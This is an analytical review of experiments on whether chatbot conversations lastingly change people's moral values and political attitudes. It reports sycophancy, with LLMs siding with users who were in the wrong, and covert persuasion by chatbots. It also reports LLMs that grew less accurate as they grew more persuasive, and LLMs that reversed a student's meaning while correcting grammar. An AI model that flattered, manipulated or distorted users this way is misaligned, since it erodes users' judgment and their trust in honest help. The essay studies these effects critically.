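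Reusing the same dilemmas is a more serious weakness. A participant who remembered settling on an answer could give it again, and a few remembered answers would change the scores a lot. If the person in the example above rejects one more act of each kind, D rises from 0.83 to 1 and U does not change. Lyu and colleagues argue, citing earlier persuasion research, that two weeks is long enough to limit carry-over from memory. But their participants had discussed each dilemma and then committed to a verdict, which is easier to remember than an answer ticked on a form. A few new dilemmas at the follow-up would have shown whether people had taken on a way of reasoning or only remembered some answers.

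### Ratings that drift towards the middle

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 53 young adults in Hong Kong. Each participant rated eight pieces of bad behaviour, such as a manager promoting a relative who does poor work, on a scale from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). After four of the ratings, a chatbot spent five minutes trying to change the participant's mind without revealing that aim. After the other four, a different chatbot discussed a harmless topic, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs. Participants then rated the behaviour again, and 47 of them rated it a third time after 14 to 16 days.

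The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency if the first rating was above 5, for strictness if it was below 5, and for a randomly chosen side if it was exactly 5. When it argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.48 to 6.98 straight after the conversation and was 6.81 two weeks later. It argued for strictness with only 26 people, whose average rating rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and then to 4.67. Teng and colleagues describe the effect as growing stronger over the two weeks, but the further change was not statistically significant in either direction.

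Both movements are towards the middle of the scale, and repeated ratings tend to drift that way without any persuasion, an effect called regression to the mean. Someone who gives the manager a 9 on a day when nepotism particularly annoys her will probably give a lower number next time. The main comparison with the cats-and-dogs condition does not remove this effect, because high ratings that fell and low ratings that rose cancelled out in that condition's average, whereas the researchers counted both as successes for the persuasive chatbot.

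Teng and colleagues answer this objection by splitting the harmless conversations the same way, by whether the first rating was above or below 5. Within the session, the ratings in neither half changed significantly, while the ratings the chatbot had argued about did. This is a good answer for the immediate effect.

The reply works less well for the two weeks that followed. The high ratings in the harmless condition fell, which the researchers attribute to regression to the mean. The ratings that the chatbot had lowered stayed about the same, so the researchers conclude that the persuasion lasted. But if unpersuaded people's ratings fell while persuaded people's ratings stayed the same, the difference the chatbot had made was shrinking. Measuring how much of it remained would require comparing the two sets of high ratings from the first occasion to the last, and the reply compares only the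 second occasion with the third. So the experiment gives decent evidence that five minutes of conversation can shift a moral rating, but much weaker evidence that the shift lasts two weeks.

Participants found the persuasive and the harmless chatbots about equally likeable and equally convincing. Teng and colleagues infer that people did not notice the attempt to influence them, though they did not ask directly. (Whether hidden persuasion of this sort is manipulation is a separate question.)

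### Changed verdicts and changed values

How a person judges a case depends on both her values and how she pictures the case. When the chatbot in the Hong Kong experiment argued for leniency, it was instructed to raise points such as motives, pressure, missing information and whether the damage could be repaired. A participant who comes to picture the manager as under heavy pressure from his family is judging a somewhat different act by the same standard. If she had instead come to care less about fairness, we might expect her to want a lighter punishment too. Yet after two weeks the persuasive chatbot had no detectable overall effect on how much punishment people wanted. Teng and colleagues reply that their chatbot was aimed at ratings of immorality, and that punishment is a different kind of judgment. That may be so, but an effect limited to the question discussed does not look much like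 a change in values.

Lyu and colleagues' scores are closer to values because they summarise verdicts on many different cases. To look for effects beyond the dilemmas, their second experiment also asked participants to rate 11 proposed government policies that the chatbots had not discussed. The researchers estimated that the deontological chatbot strengthened people's deontological inclination, which in turn lowered their agreement with ten of the 11 policies. The utilitarian chatbot had no comparable effect.

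The result deserves to be taken seriously because a changed value would carry over to new questions in this way. The pattern is odd, though, because the ten policies included free choice on abortion, a ban on most private gun ownership, compulsory vaccination, compulsory military service and the torture of terrorists, and it is hard to think of a moral rule that forbids all of these. The researchers had predicted the pattern, reasoning that people who are anxious to avoid doing wrong are wary of endorsing any change. But people who have just learned to say no to one proposal after another may simply go on saying no. Participants answered the policy questions in the same session in which they used the chatbot, so their answers don't show whether either tendency lasts.

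Neither team gave its participants a general values questionnaire. Their results concern moral judgments about described cases, which lie somewhere between attitudes and values.

### Political attitudes after one month and after ten

The studies of political persuasion are much larger and measure attitudes. In *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025) showed with 4,829 participants that even a written message from an LLM can shift opinions on issues such as a carbon tax. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* that interactive or personally tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

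*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin et al., 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 LLMs and 707 political issues. Conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same LLM. On average, it moved people's agreement with a policy by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale. One month later, 36% to 42% of the shift that GPT-4o had produced remained.

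In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested LLMs that argued for one of the two leading candidates in elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. More than 2,300 Americans talked to one for about six minutes (Science News, *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*). Those who had opposed the candidate moved roughly 2 to 4 points out of 100 towards that candidate. Bailey and Torres (2025) put the larger shift at about four times the average effect of traditional political advertisements in *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*. About a third of the effect remained after a month, according to the commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters*. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and Nature Asia (2025) cautions that the effect may not occur in a real campaign, where people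 can ignore the AI.

The longest follow-up is in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which compared LLMs with people as persuaders in text conversations about ten British policy questions. The people ranged from random members of the public to professional fundraisers and champion debaters, and the best of them could win £1,000. The LLMs moved attitudes by about 14 points, compared with 8.3 for the debaters. In September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, 2,782 participants rated the policies again. Among these participants, the effect of the LLMs had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3).

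| Study | What shifted | Effect at once | Follow-up | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyu and colleagues | Deontological inclination, gap between groups | 0.90 standard deviations | 2 weeks | 59% |
| Lyu and colleagues | Utilitarian inclination, gap between groups | 0.98 standard deviations | 2 weeks | 74% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) | Policy attitudes, GPT-4o | About 9 points of 100 | 1 month | 36% to 42% |
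| Lin and colleagues | Preference between US candidates | About 2 to 4 points of 100 | 1 month | About a third |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) | Policy attitudes, LLM persuaders | 12.9 points of 100 | 5 to 10 months | 14% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) | Policy attitudes, human persuaders | 7.3 points of 100 | 5 to 10 months | 5%, and possibly none |

The Hong Kong experiment is missing from the table because the drift in its ratings makes any such percentage unreliable.

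LLMs seem to achieve these shifts mainly by supplying information. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, telling the LLM to give plenty of facts and evidence worked best. Telling it to appeal to the listener's moral values worked less well than just telling it to be as persuasive as possible. In the Canadian experiment by Lin and colleagues, one LLM arguing for the Conservative candidate, Pierre Poilievre, raised the share of people who intended to vote for him by 7.2 percentage points. When the researchers told the LLM to avoid facts, the gain was only 2.5 points. The information need not be true, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that the instructions and training methods that made LLMs more persuasive often made them less accurate too.

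All this suggests that political persuasion by LLMs mostly changes people's beliefs, which in turn change their attitudes. Someone who stops supporting a policy because she now thinks it will not work may still have the same values, like the woman who gave up fair-trade coffee, and a better source of facts could lead her to support it again.

### People as persuaders

*Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* summarises an older meta-analysis by Huang and Wang, which covered 121 experiments and found that AI and human communicators did not differ in their effect on attitudes. LLMs did better in the 2026 contest, where none of the 275 people who argued against them in the first two studies was reliably better than the LLMs. The LLMs' advantage seems to come from the volume of text they produced. They wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters took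 a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited an LLM to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters they had coached.

The LLMs were more persuasive on the day, but the evidence that their effects last longer is weak. After five to ten months, the effect of the human persuaders was 0.4 points, with a confidence interval from −1.1 to 1.9. If human persuasion had faded at the same rate as AI persuasion, with about 14% of the initial effect remaining, the human effect would have been about 1 point, which is well inside that interval. The LLMs' remaining effect may therefore have been larger simply because they had moved people further to start with.

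Teng and colleagues suggest that persuasion by AI may outlast ordinary social influence, citing a 2014 finding that conformity to other people's opinions disappears within three days. But conforming to other people's opinions is a different process from spending five minutes discussing the reasons for a view. Conversation between people is a fairer comparison, and field experiments have found that talking to canvassers can have lasting effects on political attitudes.

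Exercises that involve no AI can also have effects that last for weeks. In the review by Russo and colleagues, an effect of 0.43 standard deviations remained four weeks after the kindness exercise. That is in the same range as the two-week gaps found by Lyu and colleagues, and it comes from an actual measure of values. The comparison is rough because the gap between two groups pushed in opposite directions tends to be larger than the gap between one such group and people left alone. Still, these results don't suggest that views acquired from a chatbot last unusually long. Chatbots do reach more people, since hundreds of millions already talk to them every week, while a psychologist has to recruit people for an exercise.

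Persuasion's effects on behaviour have so far proved less lasting than its effects on attitudes. In the final study by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants received £1 and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. An LLM raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave the same people another £1, and neither effect was detectable. Generosity is close to what Schwartz calls benevolence, so a large, lasting change in that value should have shown up in the second gift.

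### What a follow-up of weeks can establish

A follow-up after two weeks or a month can rule out the most short-lived effects. Participants may agree with a chatbot out of politeness, or because a topic is fresh in their minds, as seems to have happened in the experiment by Rahman and colleagues. If a gap remains weeks later, and the researchers have accounted for memory and drift, the way people judge the matter has changed.

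But researchers can't distinguish a slow fade from a permanent change with only one later measurement. On the utilitarian score, 74% of the shift remained after two weeks. This could happen if the shift lost 14% of its remaining size every week, in which case only 2% would be left after half a year. It could also happen if 26% of the shift was superficial and vanished at once while the rest was permanent, and then 74% would still be left after half a year. To separate these possibilities, researchers would have to measure the same people several times over a much longer period.

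The political studies suggest what such measurements might show. If attitudes lost 60% of their shift every month, as the one-month figures suggest, about 1% would remain after five months and almost nothing after ten. The 2026 follow-up found that 14% remained. Even the bottom of its confidence interval, 0.4 points, is more than a constant rate of fading would leave. Most of the effect therefore seems to fade quickly, and a small part slowly or not at all. This conclusion needs checking, because it combines different experiments with different LLMs, and Hackenburg and colleagues did not preregister the follow-up. If it holds, extrapolating from the first month will underestimate the lasting effect, though that effect is small.

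One conversation is also a poor model of how people use chatbots. If someone discusses politics with the same LLM every week, each conversation may renew the shift in her views before it fades, or she may stop responding to arguments she has heard before. Hackenburg and colleagues name the effect of repeated conversations as a question for future research, and it is probably the most important one for irreversibility.

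### Arguing people back

These shifts would be easy to reverse, even where they do not fade, if a second conversation could cancel the first. Neither the two moral experiments nor the two large studies by Hackenburg and colleagues tested this. A direct test would start with people whom an LLM had persuaded a month earlier. A random half would hear the opposite case from another LLM, while the rest talked about something else. Comparing both halves with people who had never been persuaded would show whether counter-argument reverses all of the shift or only part of it.

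Some indirect evidence suggests that it would help. LLMs have moved people towards both Trump and Harris, and towards both moral rules and consequences. In the conspiracy study, argument weakened beliefs that participants already held and that many people think of as immune to argument. This counts against lock-in, at least for factual beliefs. But those participants had agreed to a long exchange with a patient opponent, and outside an experiment a persuaded person may never look for such an exchange.

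It is easier to help people resist persuasion than to reverse it. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT tried to talk people out of common misconceptions about economics, and it was less successful with those who had been warned that it was politically biased. Such a warning can protect someone who has not yet changed her mind. Once she has, distrust of the other side's chatbot could make her harder to persuade back.

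## Advice, writing help and delegated judgment

People who ask a chatbot for help have less reason to be on guard than people who argue with it about politics, who can usually tell that its replies all push one way. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether her widowed father should move into a care home. The answer may include a lot about her career and little about what her father wants. She may send her brother a message the chatbot wrote, and come to believe it. If she handles all her hard decisions this way, she may also get out of the habit of thinking them through.

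Short experiments show that the considerations an AI system raises and the wording it suggests can both shift what people say they think. It is much less certain that people's judgment weakens with disuse, but that possibility matters most for lasting change. None of these effects would require anyone to intend them.

### Which considerations come up

A chatbot that recommends nothing still has to mention some considerations and leave out others. In the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, chatbots that made no recommendations still briefly shifted people's priorities towards personal goals. The experiment's dilemmas came from Reddit posts, and each set the poster's own interests against other people's. One poster had been offered a better-paid job in another city, but their partner liked the city they lived in. Another did most of the caring for a younger sibling with a learning disability,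 but had signed a lease two hours away.

The shift was 0.51 standard deviations with ChatGPT, 0.46 with Claude and 0.37 with Gemini, compared with people who had only read a fixed text. Participants' ratings for self-transcendence, which includes caring about other people, hardly changed. They fell relative to ratings for other values mainly because ratings in general went up.

The researchers suspect that the chatbots' own leanings caused the shift. Earlier audits found that commercial LLMs favour values common in Western, educated and rich countries, where people tend to give more weight to autonomy and achievement. But the experiment cannot confirm this. The chatbot groups spent nearly four minutes longer on this part of the session than the readers, whose text only restated points already in the dilemma. The shift could therefore have come from what the chatbots mentioned or from thinking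 about the problem for longer. Participants' opinions of their chatbot did not detectably predict how far they shifted, so a company could not find such an effect by asking users whether they were satisfied.

The gap between the groups closed in the next task. About a third of that change came from the readers, who shifted towards personal goals without talking to a chatbot. The chatbot groups kept a little of their increase, but no more than the readers had gained by then.

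What a summary emphasizes can also affect people's opinions, even when they only want facts. Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, gave 1,912 participants summaries of two events in American history: the 1919 Seattle general strike, and the 1968 student protests that led universities to set up ethnic studies departments. Some read Wikipedia's account. Others read one by GPT-4o, which the researchers had asked to write as a historian and teacher, or as someone with liberal or conservative opinions. All the summaries were factually accurate. Participants then answered questions on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

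| Summary | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal | 3.67 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative | 3.36 | −0.13 |

The default summaries moved opinion about as far as the deliberately conservative ones did, but in the opposite direction. Shu and colleagues describe this as a shift from a moderate stance towards a somewhat liberal one, which overstates a change of a tenth of a point. They found no detectable effect of the default summaries when they analysed liberals, moderates and conservatives separately. The comparison also can't establish which text was slanted, since Wikipedia's editors choose what to emphasise too. Karell says in AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias* that the effects are modest but could compound in people who often ask chatbots for facts. That is possible,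 but participants gave their opinions straight after reading, and nobody has tested the effect of reading such summaries for a year.

### Advice that takes the user's side

Sycophancy is the tendency of LLMs to flatter users and agree with them too readily. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 LLMs with people who had answered similar requests for advice. The LLMs endorsed what the user had done, or planned to do, 49% more often than the people did. The paper also tested the LLMs on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members vote on who was in the wrong in a quarrel. The members had blamed the writer in all of these posts, but the LLMs took the writer's side in 51% of them.

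To find out how this affects users, the researchers asked 800 Americans to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns. Some used a chatbot about as sycophantic as leading commercial systems, and the rest used one that the researchers had made less sycophantic. People who used the more sycophantic chatbot rated themselves more in the right, by 1.03 points on a seven-point scale, and were less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 0.49 points. Two further experiments, in which 1,605 people imagined themselves in someone else's quarrel and read a single reply, found larger differences. Whether the reply sounded warm or mechanical made no detectable difference, nor did whether participants thought a person or an AI had written it.

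A possible reason is that sycophantic replies leave the other person out. The preprint of the same paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), reports an exploratory analysis in which the sycophantic chatbot mentioned the other person and their perspective significantly less often. If that is the reason, the user still cares as much about fairness but applies the same standard to a one-sided picture of the quarrel. A phone call with the other person could correct that picture, but the user is now less likely to make one.

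The figures compare two chatbots, so part of the gap may come from the less sycophantic one making people doubt themselves. They also describe what people intended to do immediately afterwards. Cheng and colleagues describe a more lasting danger, a feedback loop. Participants trusted the sycophantic chatbot more, rated its answers about 9% higher and were more willing to use it again. Companies that train LLMs on users' ratings will therefore tend to make them more sycophantic, and people who like being told they are right will keep using them.

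### Words people adopt as their own

People often come to believe what they write down. In the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, participants borrowed from their chatbots when they wrote their advice, but how much a person borrowed did not explain how far their values shifted. The word overlap between participants' texts and their own chatbot's messages was 5 to 7 percentage points higher than the overlap with messages the same LLM had sent someone else about the same dilemma. Participants reused single words and ideas and hardly ever whole phrases.

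Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues tested the effect of borrowed wording more directly in two experiments published in *Science Advances* in 2026. Dolan (2026) explains in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* that 1,485 people in the first experiment wrote a short essay on standardised testing in schools. Some had an autocomplete tool that offered phrases of about 24 words, all favouring the tests, which they could accept by pressing tab. On a five-point scale, these people ended up almost half a point closer to the tool's position than people who wrote unaided. The tool also shifted views more than reading the same arguments as a list before writing.

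The second experiment, with 1,097 people, covered the death penalty, votes for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms and fracking. This time the researchers had asked for participants' opinions weeks earlier, so they could measure how each person's views changed. Participants with the biased tool shifted towards its position, while the views of those without it stayed the same.

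About three-quarters of those who used the tool called its suggestions reasonable and balanced, and most denied that it had influenced them, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. About 30% of the tool's users in the first experiment accepted none of its suggestions, but their attitudes shifted too, so adopting the tool's words is not the whole explanation. A person who rejects a sentence about cruel and unusual punishment has still read it while deciding what to say, and may go on to make the same point in her own words. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments could not establish why attitudes shifted. People may infer their opinions from what they have written, adjust their opinions to avoid contradicting it, or have the tool's arguments fresh in mind.

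In the second experiment, the researchers told some participants about the tool's bias before they started and others straight afterwards, but neither group shifted less than people who were told nothing. This surprised the researchers, and other experiments have had different results. As described earlier, people who were warned that ChatGPT was politically biased were harder to persuade. Vicente and Matute found that people helped by a biased AI in a simulated medical diagnosis kept making its mistakes when they later worked alone, and *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that a warning reduced this effect.

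The tasks differ in ways that could explain this. In the diagnosis task the rules were clear and the AI's errors were easy to see, so a warned participant could check each suggestion, but an essay on the death penalty has no correct answer to check against. Someone arguing with a chatbot can also treat it as an opponent, while someone writing an essay is concentrating on what to write next. Williams-Ceci wonders whether a warning would work better if it appeared beside each biased suggestion.

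A writing tool can also change what a text says without changing its writer's mind. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026), 100 people wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and 55 of them, chosen at random, could use an LLM as they liked. Heavy use of the LLM went with a nearly 70% increase in essays that took no side. The researchers attribute this increase to the LLM, but they randomized only access to it, and participants chose how much to use it. About half of those with access chose to generate much of their text with it, and people with no strong view may have been more willing to do so.

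Better evidence that LLMs alter meaning comes from essays on self-driving cars that 86 students wrote in 2021. Abdulhai and colleagues gave three LLMs the students' drafts and an expert's comments, then compared the LLMs' revisions with the students' own. The LLMs changed the meaning far more than the students did, and all in much the same direction, even when the researchers asked them only to correct grammar. One student had written that the perks of self-driving cars did not outweigh the cons, so America was perhaps not ready for them. In correcting this, an LLM wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, which reverses the student's reason so that it no longer supports the conclusion.

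If people take their views partly from their own writing, someone whose essays keep coming out neutral might lose some of their convictions, though nobody has shown this. The heavy users in the first experiment complained more often that the essay was not in their voice, and people have less reason to adopt the opinions in a text they don't recognise as their own.

### Judgment that people stop practising

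The philosopher Shannon Vallor argues in *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2015) that moral skills could decline if technology takes over the situations in which people exercise them, just as craftsmen's skills declined when machines took over their work. Her examples include robots that look after the elderly. She starts from Aristotle's view that people become good through practice. To be kind, a man with good intentions still has to notice that a colleague is upset, work out whether she wants company, and find something to say that helps. He learns this by trying, getting it wrong and trying again. Vallor does not think the decline of moral skills is inevitable, because technology can also give people more moral practice, which she calls upskilling.

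The comparison with craftsmen has limits, because everyday life provides a lot of moral practice that nobody can delegate. A weaver replaced by a loom may never weave again, but someone who asks a chatbot how to handle a quarrel still has to face the other person. The argument is therefore more convincing for people who delegate nearly all their decisions in some part of life, and for children, who may never acquire a skill that adults have only allowed to weaken.

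In *Autonomy by Design*, Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) define domain-specific autonomy as a person's ability to govern their own actions within a particular field, such as medicine, finance or education. They divide it into skilled competence, the ability to make informed judgments in the field, and authentic value formation, the ability to develop values about the field that are really one's own. For example, a teacher might let an AI system mark her pupils' essays. If nothing reliably shows her when the system has made a mistake, she can't tell which marks to check, and her competence is of little use. Her values may also shift without her noticing, so that if the system rewards tidy structure, she comes to care more about tidiness than about originality. She also loses the hesitation over marks through which she used to find out what she valued in an essay.

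There seems to be no direct evidence that moral judgment weakens with disuse, only evidence about other skills. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, 28.4% of the time before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. Doctors may have got out of practice, though the study was observational and other changes at the clinics could explain some of the drop. Spotting a growth is also very different from judging what one owes a friend. The people who went on making a biased AI's mistakes had picked up a bad habit rather than lost an ability.

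A decline in moral judgment is hard to measure. A missed adenoma is a clear error, but people disagree about the right answer to a moral dilemma, so researchers can't simply count mistakes. They could instead count how many of the relevant considerations a person notices without help, before and after a year of relying on a chatbot. The lack of a clear measure also makes recovery harder. A doctor whose detection rate falls can see the figures and retrain, but someone whose moral judgment has become cruder would need that same judgment to notice the decline.

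### What happens in real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched about 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 for signs of delegated judgment. Several of the researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The team looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions, and graded each risk as none, mild, moderate or severe. For value judgments, a user who asks Claude whether she is a good person counts as a moderate risk, and one who says she trusts only Claude's ethical guidance counts as severe. The team also looked for signs that the harm had occurred.

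| What the conversation could distort | Conversations with a severe risk | Conversations with signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgments | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | None detected |
| Actions | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | 0.018% |

Severe cases were rare, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 that carried a severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of those about software, the most common subject. In one group of conversations, often more than 50 exchanges long, people asked what to write to a romantic partner or prospect, and Claude gave them the exact words, the emojis and how many hours to wait before sending them. Some users who had sent messages Claude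 drafted came back and expressed regret, saying things like "it wasn't me".

Two versions of Claude sorted the conversations. The first discarded irrelevant ones, such as purely technical conversations, and kept almost 90% of those with any moderate or severe risk or a related warning sign, such as emotional dependence. A more capable version then graded those that remained, and its grade was within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time. That is a lenient test on a four-level scale, since it counts "moderate" and "severe" as agreeing. Small errors also matter because severe cases are rare. If one conversation in a thousand is severe, and the software wrongly marks one in a thousand of the others as severe, about half of the cases it marks as severe are false alarms.

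Sharma and colleagues detected no distorted value judgments, which left empty the cell of the table that bears most directly on values, but this is weak evidence that there were none. They could see only single conversations, so they relied on users who came back and expressed regret or resentment. A user whose values had really changed would not complain, because she would agree with the advice. Sharma and colleagues also say that finding no cases does not mean there were none.

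The researchers also describe how small effects could become hard to reverse. Someone who takes a job or ends a friendship based on judgments that are not her own ends up in situations that reflect those judgments. Over time she has fewer occasions to act on what she used to care about. The researchers compare this to people who lose themselves in a relationship for decades. Their data can't show whether this happens, because they didn't follow anyone over time.

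In a separate set of conversations on which users left feedback, the share with moderate or severe risks rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers do not know why, and the rise may reflect a change in who left feedback. Users also gave these riskier conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, much as participants in the sycophancy experiments preferred the chatbot that took their side.

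### Help with finding out what one values

People have always relied on others to help them think, and taking advice does not usually weaken their judgment. Sharma and colleagues do not consider a patient disempowered for deferring to a good doctor, or a sailor for forgetting how to steer by the stars because he has satellite navigation. They think losing a skill matters only when a person needs it to see the world accurately, to sense what matters to her or to act on it. An assistant that asks good questions might strengthen those abilities, especially in someone who has nobody else to talk to.

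Rahman and colleagues list several systems built with this aim. ProberBot asks people questions while they make investment decisions. ExtendAI comments on reasons that users have already written down. Reflecti-Mate asks about personal decisions without telling users what to do. There is some reason to expect such systems to help with values. In the review by Russo and colleagues, people who had worked through reasons for or against equality were better able to withstand an attack on it, and a chatbot could easily lead someone through that exercise. The sycophancy experiments also give the hopeful view some support. People who used the less sycophantic chatbot to discuss a quarrel were more willing to apologise than those whose chatbot told them they were right, so much depends on how companies train these systems.

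The chatbots in the experiment by Rahman and colleagues were also there to help people reflect, yet they shifted people's priorities. The average shift was towards ambition with all three chatbots, and it had mostly gone by the next task. A defender could reply that people thought harder and realised ambition mattered more to them than they had admitted. But if each person had been discovering her own values, we would expect some to move towards ambition and others towards family or tradition. The shift could still be a discovery if most people normally play down their ambition, but we would then expect it to last longer than half an hour.

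One simple precaution is to think before asking AI. Naaman told Science News that he writes down his own thoughts first, so that he knows the idea began with him. His notes give him something to compare with the AI's version, which the people using the autocomplete tool did not have. But he would still need to make the comparison, as would the student whose sentence about self-driving cars was reversed.

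## How shifts become fixed across a population and between generations

Someone who thinks a chatbot has changed her for the worse can stop using it, read something else or talk to a friend. A whole society may find it harder to go back, even if each of its members could. Suppose most people in a country come to think that looking after an old parent at home wastes a career. A man who changes his mind needs an employer who will give him time off, sisters who will share the work and neighbours who don't find him odd, and all of that depends on what other people value. Many people might go back if enough others did, but nobody knows how many would.

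As fewer people defend the old view, it appears in fewer articles and conversations. Children then come across it less often, and new LLMs are trained on less text that contains it.

### The loop between LLMs and their users

LLMs learn from people's writing and ratings, and some users adopt an opinion or a phrase from an LLM's answers. Those users then write essays and comments, rate more answers and start new conversations, and some of this material goes into training the next LLM. A recommender system and its user form a similar loop, but each user's reactions to an LLM can also affect what everyone else reads.

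Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, predict that this loop will eventually lead a population to settle on false beliefs that opposing evidence can hardly change. In their mathematical model, one LLM and N − 1 people try to estimate an unknown number. In every round, each person takes a new measurement, which is right on average but has some random error. She combines all her measurements with the LLM's latest estimate. The LLM then combines everyone's estimates and reports the result to all of them. The people don't talk to one another.

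The LLM gives each person's estimate a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the LLM's estimate a weight of λ₂. A weight of 1 means taking the other's stated certainty at face value, and 0.1 means counting it for a tenth as much.

The trouble comes from double counting. The LLM's estimate already includes what one user, Maria, told it, but she treats it as independent confirmation and becomes more confident. The LLM then counts her greater confidence as new evidence. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group never settles on the truth if

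(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1,

and that it does reach the truth if the product is 1 or less.

If an LLM gives Maria's measurement a weight of 0.1, and each of 100 people gives the LLM's version a weight of 0.1, each person ends up giving the measurement a weight of 0.01. Its total weight across the group is then 1, the same as at the start. If both weights are 0.09, the total shrinks to 81% of its previous value each round and soon becomes negligible. If both are 0.11, the total grows by 21% each round. After 50 rounds, Maria's one measurement counts almost 14,000 times, along with any error it contained. New measurements keep arriving, but they start with a weight of 1 and never catch up with the early ones.

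Maria could get the right answer at any point by ignoring the LLM and averaging her own measurements. In this model, the false belief is permanent for a group that keeps consulting the LLM, even though one person can easily escape it.

Qiu and colleagues call their condition relatively weak, because with 100 people it requires weights only a little above 0.1. They also acknowledge that people tend to trust each source less as a group grows, which makes the condition harder to meet. If the LLM gave its 100 users a weight of 0.01 each, so that together they counted as much as one fully trusted source, the condition would become λ₂ > 1, meaning people would have to trust the LLM more than they trust themselves. The paper does not estimate either weight for a real system.

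Engineers may also be able to reduce the double counting. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) describes LLMs trained to give less weight to reports that only repeat earlier ones. In a simulated exchange where people passed on the LLM's claims without adding evidence, this training reduced three measures of drift and error by 65% to 91% on average.

### Simulated opinions and real conversations

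Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with LLMs, using 100 copies of a small model, GPT-4.1-Nano, to play people with opinions on four questions from a Reddit debating forum, including whether population decline is good for future generations. Another copy played an expert who summarised the group's opinions and reported back to each simulated person. On all four questions, the opinions ended up bunched near one end of a scale from 0 to 1. On whether history would consider the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg a failure for not retiring, the average moved from about 0.5 to about 0.9.

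Repeatedly summarising a divided group should move opinions towards the middle, so the movement to an extreme probably comes partly from how this particular LLM writes and revises opinions. The simulated people also received no new evidence, unlike those in the mathematical model, and had no friends to argue with. Groups made up only of LLMs are an unreliable guide to groups that include people. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) summarises an experiment on networks that revised stories, in which AI-only groups lost diversity and mixed groups balanced creativity and diversity better.

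Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence about real users in WildChat, a record of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI's LLMs over about a year, through a website other than OpenAI's. Software extracted the concepts in users' messages and arranged them in a tree, with related concepts on nearby branches. The researchers measured diversity by how far apart two randomly chosen concepts tended to be in the tree. Their main analysis covered the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

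By this measure, diversity fell over the year among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. The trend turned downwards on all three dates when the site switched to a newer version of one of these LLMs. In a separate analysis of the most active 1% of users, updates were associated with lower diversity on all six measures tested. Only two of these results were statistically significant, and the result for the main measure was not (p = 0.07).

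The hypothesis predicts this timing, since each version had learned from more recent human data. But versions differ in many other ways, and Qiu and colleagues say they are not certain why the drops occurred. The measure also records what people bring up, which may be much the same for two users with opposite views on abortion. A loss of diversity is at most an early sign of lock-in, since opinions can also converge because the evidence is good, as they did on whether smoking causes cancer.

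### From false beliefs to values

The proof concerns beliefs that measurement can correct, and nobody can measure how much fairness matters. Qiu and colleagues suggest that where there is no objective truth, a population may converge on harmful views, such as support for slavery, but their proof does not cover that case. A similar model of values would have no true answer to compare them with, so it could show at most that early accidents decide which values a group ends up with, not that those values are wrong.

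People get some correction from outside the feedback loop between them and AI. A man who has put his career before his friends may find himself lonely at fifty. But this kind of evidence arrives slowly and is easy to explain away, particularly if he talks it over with the LLM that encouraged his choice.

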